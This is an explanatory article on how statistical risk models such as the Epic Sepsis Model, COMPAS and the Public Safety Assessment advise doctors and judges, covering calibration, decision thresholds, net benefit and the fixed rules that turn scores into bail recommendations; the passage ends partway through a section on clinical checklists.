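# Using model probabilities to advise doctors and judges who make the final decision

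## The model as adviser and the human as decider

Clinical and judicial risk prediction uses statistical models to estimate something about a person that a doctor or judge cannot yet observe, such as whether a patient is developing a disease or whether a defendant will commit another offence. A model here means any statistical system that turns recorded facts into a probability, a score or a ranked list, from a points table that a clerk adds up by hand to a large language model. In most hospitals and courts the model only advises. A human, the decider, reads its output alongside everything else in the case and makes the choice that takes effect. Researchers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether formulas or experts predict better. A hospital or court that buys a model also needs to know whether its doctors or judges decide better with it.

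The Epic Sepsis Model is hospital software that recalculates a patient's sepsis score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. When the score reaches 25, an alert appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Of the stays in which the score reached 25, 14.5% involved sepsis, which is about six false alarms for every true one. The score is not itself a probability, so this percentage is the doctor's closest estimate of the patient's chance of sepsis. The doctor could start antibiotics, order a blood test and wait, or carry on with the round.

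ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes the case of Paul Zilly, who came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, in February 2013 to be sentenced for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and the defence had agreed. But the judge had also seen Zilly's results from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him at high risk of future violent crime. Babler rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. That November, after one of the tool's creators testified that he disliked the idea of COMPAS being the sole evidence for a decision, Babler cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

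"High risk" sounds more definite than 14%, but it also stands for a frequency, and a judge who hears only the label cannot tell whether that frequency is 20% or 1%. When ProPublica followed up people whom the same software had scored in Broward County, Florida, only 20% of those predicted to commit violent crimes did so within two years. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports a far lower frequency among people awaiting trial in 2017 and 2018. About 1% of those released with a violence flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of those released without one, so the flag did identify a group with twice the risk.

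### Three arrangements, three questions

Studies in this field compare three arrangements. In the first, the human alone, a doctor or judge decides without a model. In the second, the aided human, the doctor or judge sees the model's output before deciding, as Babler did. In the third, the model alone, the output determines the decision. For example, every patient above a given score gets treatment, or every defendant below one is released. Most hospitals and courts that have a model use it to aid a human. In research on courts, the model alone exists mainly in simulations, where researchers work out what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

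*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, divides the evidence into three kinds. Studies of predictive validity measure how closely the model's own predictions match what later happens. Studies of model against human test whether those predictions are more accurate than an unaided judge's. Studies of model plus human examine what happens to decisions when judges receive the prediction as advice. The review compares these to the stages of testing a drug, from basic safety, to a comparison with current practice, to a large trial on the outcomes that matter. A tool can pass one stage and fail the next. It can predict reoffending fairly well but no better than judges do, or predict better than judges but leave their decisions unchanged because they disregard it.

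A better predictor can fail to help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a doctor and a model each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 100 patients. Both are right for 60 patients and both are wrong for 10. They disagree on the other 30, of which the model gets 20 right and the doctor gets 10. Alone, the doctor gets 70 right and the model gets 80.

If the doctor now sees the model's verdicts, presumably nothing changes where the two agree, so the result depends on how the doctor handles the 30 disagreements. A doctor who always keeps to the first opinion still gets 70 cases right and gains nothing from the model. One who always defers to the model gets 80 right, and one who tosses a coin over each disagreement averages 75. A doctor who always knew when to trust the model would get 90 right. One who deferred only when the model was wrong would get 60, which is worse than having no model.

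The best outcome, usually called complementarity, is for the aided human to be more accurate than either the human or the model alone. To achieve this in the example, the doctor would have to settle more than 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly. This is hard because the doctor must know when the model is wrong, and a good diagnostician may not be good at that. An override is any decision by the doctor that departs from the model's recommendation. Automation bias is the error of following the model's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. The doctor in this example could make up to ten such errors.

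### The basic measures on 100 cases

Predictions need to be judged by several measures, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The table shows another 100 invented patients, ten of whom have a disease, grouped by the probability a model gave them.

| Probability from the model | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
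| 2% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| All patients | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose the hospital sets its threshold at 20% and acts on any probability above it. The model then flags the 20 patients in the top row. Fourteen of them are false positives, flagged but healthy. Four patients further down are false negatives, ill but not flagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 76 of 90, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The arithmetic is the same in a court, where a true case is a person who goes on to reoffend.

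Positive predictive value matters most to a doctor responding to an alert, because sensitivity and specificity assume it is already known who is ill. It also depends heavily on how common the disease is. The sepsis model that Tuttle and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, both slightly better than the invented model's. Its positive predictive value was only half as high, because sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, compared with 10% in the invented example. The model produced about 650 true alerts and about 3,800 false ones.

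Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a model when true cases are rare. The hypothetical model is right about 82 of 100 patients. A rule that never flagged anyone would be right about 90 but would miss all 10 patients who have the disease.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require choosing a threshold. It measures how often the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting a tie as half. The table contains 900 such pairs. The six ill patients in the top row each outrank 76 healthy ones and tie with 14, which contributes 498 in total, and the other four ill patients contribute 212. The AUC is 710 out of 900, or 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

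A high AUC does not guarantee that most alerts are right. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same sepsis model at four American health systems, with the threshold at each set so that the model caught 60% of cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and one alert in five there was right. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85, but one alert in four was right because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

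Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies of the outcome. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated. Exactly 30% of the patients given a probability of 30% are ill, and the lower rows match as well. Doubling every probability, to 60%, 20% and 4%, would not change the ranking of patients, so the AUC would still be 0.79. But a doctor who read 60% for a patient whose real chance of illness was 30% might operate when a further test would have been enough. Doctors and judges therefore need calibration to use a model's numbers as probabilities, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that very few validation studies of court tools report it.

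All of these figures also depend on what counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each hospital stay once, using the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. They then evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly count is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences, although its results depend on the time window the researchers choose.

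A model's accuracy is also hard to measure when human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, as in courts and in hospitals that test only some patients. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where researchers learn whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them may not hold for the defendants whom judges detained.

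### What the human adds and takes away

One reason to keep a human decider, even when the model predicts better, is that the human may have information the model lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the model's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge can see but the model's data lack, and the review's examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. ε is noise, meaning noticeable cues that predict little or nothing. An aided human can beat the model if U improves the human's predictions more than ε worsens them.

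The classic example of a valuable U comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical vs. Statistical Prediction* argued for formulas over clinical judgement. A formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, a fact the formula leaves out, and rightly predicts that he will stay at home. The fracture is beyond dispute and makes the outcome almost certain. Meehl thought clinicians rarely have a fact of that quality, and so should rarely set aside a sound formula. People often use his example to argue nearly the opposite, in defence of human discretion. Much of the later dispute about overrides is over how often doctors and judges are right to think their extra knowledge is as reliable and decisive as the broken leg.

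Deciders also have aims that no prediction covers. Judges sentence people partly to punish and deter, and a low chance of reoffending does not determine what punishment someone deserves. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges to use risk scores, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be scored as low risk because he probably had a job, while a drunk man would look high risk because he was homeless. Boessenecker found the scores useful for setting probation conditions and treatment, but cautioned colleagues against using them to determine who belongs in prison. Even judges who agree on a defendant's risk may disagree about which mistake is worse. A strict judge jails more people who would have done no harm in order to release fewer who will, and a lenient judge does the opposite.

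Leaving the decision to a human also keeps a person responsible for it. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide to a widely used American pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, states that the tool does not replace judicial discretion. Babler had to explain the sentence in open court, and Zilly's lawyer could challenge the explanation and get the term reduced. Nobody could have challenged COMPAS's calculations in the same way, because its maker kept them secret. This benefit is lost if the judge approves whatever the score suggests without weighing the case, because the judge is then responsible in name only.

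But evidence also shows that human judgement is erratic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies in which judges differed enormously in their decisions on randomly assigned asylum cases, so a claimant's fate depended partly on which judge heard the case. In experiments with written cases, professional judges have shown anchoring (a pull towards the first number they heard) and neglect of base rates. They may also use less of the file than they believe. Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found in 2001 that a rule with only two factors best described how about three quarters of their participants decided on bail. That finding casts doubt on the idea that judges weigh every detail of a case, but it does not prove the decisions bad, because simple rules can be surprisingly accurate.

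A model adds another source of error, because the decider may trust its output where it is unreliable or dismiss it where it is reliable. Babler said the COMPAS score had added about six months to Zilly's original sentence, although the tool's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing.

### The models in use in late 2026

Medicine and the courts now use very different kinds of model. On many diagnostic tests, the best models match or beat doctors. The sepsis model is more modest but still uses machine learning. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and draws on 66 features of the patient's record. Wong and colleagues report that, by the company's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

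Court tools are mostly simple points scales. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record. APPR lists four that count towards the risk of missing a court date: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and a missed hearing before that. Each carries points, and the total is converted to a scale from 1 to 6. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, a study of 10,872 felony cases, found that 90% of defendants in the lowest-risk group came to court, with lower rates in the higher-risk groups. COMPAS uses a 137-item questionnaire, but researchers who tried to reconstruct its formula concluded that it also comes close to a weighted sum.

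Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that courts have less to gain from such methods because the methods do best on rich data such as images, sound and text, while a criminal record can be reduced to a few numbers. Opacity may also deter courts. Most of what researchers know about judges and risk scores therefore concerns short, old-fashioned scales, and a court study that finds no benefit from a score may be weak evidence about what a stronger model would do.

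## Turning a probability into a decision

A doctor cannot decide whether to start antibiotics from a 14% chance of sepsis alone. The doctor must also weigh the harm the drugs would do to a patient without sepsis against the benefit to a patient who has it. Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this comparison into a formula in 1975.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. A patient is either ill or healthy, and the doctor either treats or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. B, the benefit of acting on a true case, is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it. H, the harm of acting on a non-case, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If the probability of illness is p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability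 1 − p. It is worth giving when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when p is above the threshold

p* = H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If treating an ill patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 5%, and the doctor should accept up to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

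*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Each outcome is scored by the estimated percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold the model caught 98% of cancers. Choosing the threshold that gives the fewest wrong classifications would treat a missed cancer as no worse than needless surgery. In the same data that threshold was 31%, and the model caught only 88% of cancers.

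### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 (2%) are ill. The model's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, so it raises 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and misses 4 ill patients. The positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%, about the same as for the sepsis alerts in Boston. If H is 1 unit and B is 19, the threshold is 5%. Patients with an alert are well above it, while those without one have a 4 in 886 (0.45%) chance of being ill and are well below it.

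| Policy | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Total benefit in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 20 | 980 | 380 − 980 = −600 |
| Treat every alert | 16 | 98 | 304 − 98 = 206 |

Treating every alert does much better than ignoring them all, even though there are about six false alerts for every true one. If the treatment were more dangerous, and each unnecessary treatment did more than about 3.1 units of harm, the harm from the 98 false alerts would outweigh the benefit from the 16 true ones.

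Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, does the same sum but counts in true positives instead of units. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the measure, called net benefit. With N patients in total, it is

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p* / (1 − p*)

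The last term is the odds at the threshold and equals H/B. Here the net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098/19, or 0.0108. Acting on the alerts is worth as much as finding about 11 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody. Readers who weigh the two errors differently can check whether the model would help at their own thresholds.

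A model can rank patients very well and still do little to improve decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX on 894 women, 49% of whom had cancer. The AUC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit was 0.44, but the paper's counts imply that giving every woman the more extensive cancer operation would have achieved 0.43. Operating on everyone does nearly as well because about half the women had cancer and a 10% threshold treats missing a cancer as nine times worse than an unneeded operation.

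### When to test first

Doctors can often order a test before they decide. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, the doctor does nothing. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats at once. Between them, the doctor tests and follows the result. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas, in which Se is the test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and T the cost and harm of the test itself:

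testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)H + T] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

At the lower threshold, the benefit of treating the ill patients whom the test finds equals the harm from false positives plus the burden of the test itself. At the upper threshold, the harm spared to healthy patients equals the harm to ill patients whom the test misses plus the burden of the test.

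The model in the example is a test, and it adds almost no burden if it uses data already on file. If T is zero, the two thresholds are 0.65% and 19%. The average patient's 2% probability lies between them, so running the model is worthwhile. A higher T brings the thresholds closer together. The model's benefit of 206 units is about 0.2 units per patient, so a biopsy with the same accuracy would do more harm than good if its burden on each patient exceeded that amount.

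The thresholds also depend on the patient's condition, because a missed diagnosis does more harm to a sicker patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African study that gave doctors invented cases of HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. The doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and about 80% for a stable one.

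### The price of an hour's review

Asking a human to check each alert before anyone acts on it is also a test, and its main drawback for patients is delay. Suppose the check takes an hour, and the reviewer clears 78 of the 98 false alerts and confirms all 16 true ones. This spares 78 healthy patients an unnecessary treatment, a gain of 78 units, but the 16 ill patients start treatment an hour late. If the delay harms each of them by d units, the total is 16 × (19 − d) − 20, or 284 − 16d. Treating every alert immediately yields 206. Review is therefore better only if 16d is less than 78, which means the delay must harm each ill patient by less than about 4.9 units, roughly a quarter of the treatment's whole benefit.

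Reviewers also make mistakes. If this one wrongly clears one ill patient, who then gets no treatment, the total becomes 15 × (19 − d) − 20, or 265 − 15d. The loss from the hour must now be less than about 3.9 units.

| Cost of the hour to each ill patient | Treat at once | Review first | Review first, one ill patient wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 284 | 265 |
| 2 | 206 | 252 | 235 |
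| 4 | 206 | 220 | 205 |
| 6 | 206 | 188 | 175 |

Human review delays treatment. An hour spent on a careful second look does almost no harm to a patient with a slow-growing tumour, but it may do more harm than the reviewer can prevent when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing. Böttcher and Felder's T does not quite fit this case, because it assigns the same loss to every tested patient, whereas a delay harms only those who need the treatment.

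The value of review depends on how many false alerts the reviewer clears for each ill patient kept waiting, so review helps most where alerts are least reliable. Suppose the 114 alerts fall into two groups, one where 10 of 40 patients are ill (25%) and one where 6 of 74 are ill (8%). The hour's delay adds 4 units of loss for each ill patient, and the reviewer confirms every true alert and clears about four fifths of the false ones in each group. Reviewing the 25% group avoids 24 units of loss but adds 40, while reviewing the 8% group avoids 54 and adds 24. The best policy is therefore to treat the first group at once and review only the second, for a total loss of 236 units. Hospital staff who see only "alert" or "no alert" cannot follow this policy because they cannot tell which group a patient is in.

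In a crowded hospital, false alerts can also delay other patients' care. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists for specialist care are long, a false positive takes a place from a patient who needs it. H should then include the harm to that patient, which raises the threshold and makes it more valuable to clear false alerts.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the model's stated risks are accurate. Suppose instead that the model halves every risk but still ranks the patients correctly. The 25% group now appears as 12.5% and the 8% group as 4%. A doctor who follows the 5% threshold therefore leaves the 8% group untreated. This avoids 68 units of harm but forgoes 114 units of benefit, so the total drops from 206 to 160.

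Overstated risks also do harm, by leading the doctor to treat too many patients. Suppose that the patients without an alert include 136 with a true risk of 2.2%, three of whom are ill, and that the model triples every risk, so these patients appear to have a risk of 6.6%. The doctor, applying the rule correctly as before, treats them all. This gains 57 units from the three who are ill but loses 133 from the rest, so the total falls to 130.

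A badly calibrated model can be worse than no model. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated the net benefit of a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.75 for a disease that affects 20% of patients. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.124 when it was well calibrated, 0.116 when it overstated risk and 0.099 when it understated risk. Treating everybody without using a model gave a net benefit of 0.111. Milder errors may do little damage. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, 23% more women had cancer than ADNEX predicted, yet the model did better than treating everybody or treating nobody at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

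Large language models can also supply a probability on request, but its reliability varies with the task. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol attach probabilities to its answers on 1,373 medical examination questions, some of which deliberately had no valid answer. The model gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and 86% of those were right. Of the few answers it gave a probability of 80% to 90%, only 41% were right. But in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), every answer to which the same model gave at least 90% was correct, on both examination questions and diagnostic cases. The probability that an exam answer is right is different from a patient's probability of disease, but a doctor would still need to check such figures on the task at hand before comparing them with a threshold.

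### A threshold copied from another hospital

Suppose a second hospital installs the model with the same alert setting, but only 0.5% of its patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, the model raises 4 true alerts and about 100 false ones. A flagged patient has a 4% chance of being ill, which is below the 5% threshold, so treating every flagged patient loses about 24 units compared with ignoring the alerts.

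At a third hospital, 20% of patients are ill. Of every 1,000 patients there, the model misses 40 who are ill, and a patient without an alert has a 5.3% chance of illness. That is just above the treatment threshold, so the hospital would do better to treat everybody. The alert is worth following only where the base rate is between 0.65% and 19%, the two test thresholds calculated earlier.

H, B and the 5% threshold are the same at all three hospitals, but the risk that an alert stands for differs. If the software displays a probability, the problem shows up as miscalibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a model that learned from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate and may understate risk at one with a 20% rate. Calibration can also worsen within one hospital over time. The review cites a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients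 held steady over nine years while calibration deteriorated.

A model's probability is easy to correct for a change in the base rate. Before any alert, the odds of illness are 20:980 at the first hospital and 5:995 at the second, about a quarter as high. Reducing an alerted patient's odds of 16:98 by the same factor gives the correct probability of illness at the second hospital, 4%. This correction assumes that the hospitals differ only in how many patients are ill, and that ill patients look the same to the model in both places, but often they do not. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes models of antibiotic resistance built from the records of four American medical centres. Their AUC was about 0.04 lower on later patients than on patients from the same period. Adjusting the base rate cannot repair a loss of that kind, because it does not change how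 the model ranks patients.

### Whose H and whose B

Doctors, like judges, disagree about which mistake is worse. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in discussions about surgery for ovarian tumours, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for cancer surgery ranging from a 5% to a 40% probability of cancer. A doctor who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unneeded cancer operations to treat one cancer properly, while a doctor who uses the 40% threshold accepts up to 1.5.

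For tuberculosis, De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated treatment thresholds are around 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. To get from 2.5% to 25%, a doctor would have to count the harm of treatment about 13 times as heavily. Perhaps many do, since the review suggests that doctors regard a death they cause by unjustified treatment as worse than one they allow by withholding it. They may instead combine the numbers badly, since thresholds calculated from their own estimates of the separate risks were much the same as those calculated from published figures. The surveys do not settle whether the higher threshold reflects a moral view that the calculation left out or a mistake that leads to avoidable deaths.

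Punishment raises the same problem, but people agree less about the values involved. H is now the liberty lost by people who would have done no harm, and B is the benefit of sparing victims by locking up people who would have attacked them. Suppose a legislature decides that sparing one victim of violence justifies taking four years of liberty from harmless people. For a six-month detention, H is 0.5 and B is 4, so the threshold is 11%. For a two-year detention, the threshold is 33% if the longer term prevents no more crime. If the legislature chose twenty years instead of four, the thresholds would be 2.4% and 9%. Researchers can use court records to measure how often people with a given score reoffend, and they can estimate how jail affects those people's jobs and families, but this evidence can't establish whether the right figure is four years or twenty. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accordingly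 treat the choice of a cutoff in criminal justice, including whether violent crimes should have a lower one, as normative rather than empirical.

In Broward County, 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit violence went on to do so, so detaining all of them would have meant holding four harmless people for each violent one. Among defendants released with a violence flag, the rate was 1%, which would have meant holding 99 harmless people for each violent one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting H to 10 and B to 1 in the formula to match his ratio gives a threshold of 91%. Blackstone was writing about proof of past crimes, but anyone who wants to detain people on a 20% prediction needs a reason to use such a different ratio for future crimes.

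B also depends on how much crime detention prevents. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Detention that only postpones an offence until after release is like the weaker drug, so its threshold should be higher.

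### Setting the threshold in the open

There is a good case for choosing the threshold publicly, because otherwise a developer usually chooses it by default. A developer who picks the cutoff with the fewest errors is treating jailing a harmless person as exactly as bad as releasing a dangerous one, perhaps without noticing. If the threshold is published, voters and defence lawyers can dispute that judgement, and a legislature can change the threshold without rebuilding the model.

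*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) adds a technical argument for keeping the two steps apart. Developers can build a preference into a model by penalising missed cases more heavily than false alarms during training. Under the conditions of Gans's proof, the model then learns less about how cases differ, and adjusting the threshold later cannot recover that information, so it is better to train the model to give accurate probabilities and apply the preference afterwards. The proof assumes that the people using the probabilities apply the threshold correctly. Where that is too demanding, as it may be on a busy ward, Gans finds that building the preference into the model can give better decisions.

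Some people would reject this calculation altogether. A patient who accepts a risky treatment bears the harm and hopes for the benefit, so they can judge whether the trade is worth it. In court, no one person can make that judgment, because the defendant bears the harm and a stranger gets the benefit. There is also no obvious common unit for comparing a year in prison with a violent assault. And people who think it is wrong to imprison someone for what they have not yet done would still object if B were higher.

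Defenders of the formula reply that courts already make this trade. A court that detains people at a 20% risk but releases them at 10% is acting as though preventing one crime were worth jailing between four and nine harmless people, whether or not the judge would put it that way. Its decisions do have that effect, but this doesn't show that anyone has judged the trade acceptable, or that it is. The objection is strong against a court that presents a calculated threshold as the correct one, but much weaker against publishing the cutoff and the number of harmless people detained for each crime prevented, because opponents of the trade need those figures as much as its supporters do.

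## Fixed rules around a model's score

A published cutoff is one kind of fixed rule, an instruction that always gives the same output for the same input. Hospitals and courts also use fixed rules to decide whom a model may score, which actions no score can justify, and when a person must review a case.

A gate is a rule that limits who gets a score. APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) limits the Public Safety Assessment to people aged 18 and over. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) also excludes anyone charged with an offence committed in custody, such as a prisoner who assaults a guard. A hospital could use a gate to stop a sepsis model fitted to adults from scoring newborns. Without it, the software would still score them, and a doctor could not tell from the score that it was unreliable.

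A table turns the score into an action. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives the MELD score as a medical example. Doctors calculate it from blood tests, and American transplant services use it to rank patients waiting for a liver. In the courts, a grid converts Public Safety Assessment scores into advice on bail.

A hard limit blocks an action regardless of the model's score. Prescribing software can block an order for penicillin if the patient's record lists an allergy, even when the model estimates a high probability of sepsis. Similarly, under a statutory maximum of five years, a judge cannot impose a six-year sentence, however high the defendant's risk score.

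A trigger is a rule that sends a case to a person. In one Swedish breast-screening trial, two radiologists instead of one read the mammograms that a model scored as highest risk. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that involves no model. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a general order releases many people arrested for misdemeanours, but people arrested for the more serious ones go to a magistrate for a hearing.

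### From nine facts to a bail recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment produces a missed-court score and a new-arrest score, each from 1 to 6, and a flag for violence. A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, converts these into a recommendation. In the version Ben-Michael and colleagues studied in Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation to the judge was either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out of jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

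A hypothetical defendant, a 23-year-old man, is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one hearing last year.

| Fact | Missed-court points | New-arrest points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
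| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | Score of 4 | Score of 4 | No flag |

A conversion table turns the totals into scores. A missed-court total of 3 or 4 becomes a score of 4, as does a new-arrest total of 5 or 6. The violence flag requires at least 4 points.

The framework then checks for three things that automatically lead to a cash bail recommendation: a charge on a list of serious violent offences, extradition, and the violence flag. None applies to this man, so his other two scores go into a grid. The recommendation is a signature bond if both scores are below 5, and cash bail if either is 5 or 6. Both of his are below 5, so the recommendation is a signature bond.

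Small changes would reverse that result. If he had been 22, two more new-arrest points would have raised his score to 5 and changed the recommendation to cash bail. A second missed hearing in the past two years would have raised his missed-court score to 5 and also led to a recommendation of cash bail. If he had been arrested for a violent offence, he would have had two more violence points and a flag, and the recommendation would not have depended on the grid.

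Roughly, only the three scores are predictions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores are the same in every jurisdiction, while the framework reflects local circumstances and values. New Jersey's grid, set out in the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), treats the same man differently. At 23 he would have a phone call and a meeting with pretrial staff every month. At 22 he would have both every other week, but the grid would still recommend release without cash bail.

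The violence flag combines a model's score with a policy choice, the 4-point cutoff. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for other scoring rules that they could be confident would do no worse than the existing one. When they gave each new violent crime a fairly low weight, they could justify flagging fewer people, but with a high weight they could not justify any change.

The scores also don't measure whether bail would help. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant would do if released without intervention. Cash bail might prevent a crime by one defendant and make no difference to another with the same score, but the grid treats them alike. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* reports that sound studies have not shown that requiring money improves court attendance or public safety. That may partly explain why a randomised trial in Dane County, reported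 in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found no significant gain in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

### When the charge outranks the score

New Jersey's framework has 12 steps, and most concern the charge. A murder charge leads to "No Release Recommended" even if every score is at its minimum. State law requires the same recommendation for certain gun charges (New Jersey Courts, 2022). A score of 6 on either scale also leads to a provisional recommendation against release. For defendants who reach the grid, two later steps each make the recommendation one level stricter if the charge is on a list of serious or weapons offences.

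If the charge is too minor for the law to allow detention, the last step lowers a recommendation of detention or electronic monitoring to release with phone calls and meetings every other week. A person charged only with a petty offence therefore gets a recommendation of release, even with the highest possible scores.

The tool's backers now advise against most of this design. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* calls the Decision-Making Framework outdated and recommends a Release Conditions Matrix instead, which applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. It says the matrix should contain no recommendation of detention, no cash bail and no automatic increase for a serious charge. *Best Practices in Pretrial* (Alsdorf and Ireland, 2021) gave Dane County the same advice. New Jersey's 2024 revision kept the detention recommendations and the automatic increases for serious charges.

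APPR objects to automatic increases partly because they can undermine the research behind the scores. But its guide acknowledges the problem they address, which is that a person with no record who is charged with extreme violence will score very low. Many jurisdictions advise judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases.

Whether an automatic increase makes sense depends on its purpose. If officials believe that people on weapons charges reoffend more often than their scores imply, they should check this against court records before adding the increase. If they believe that a new offence by such a person would do more harm, they are lowering the threshold, and they cannot use court records to settle whether that is justified. New Jersey's framework lists the increases without giving reasons, so a defence lawyer cannot tell which argument to answer.

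### Checklists made from fitted models

Many clinical checklists are also simplified probability models. CURB-65, for patients with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over. Guidelines commonly suggest home treatment for a score of 0 or 1 and hospital care for higher scores.

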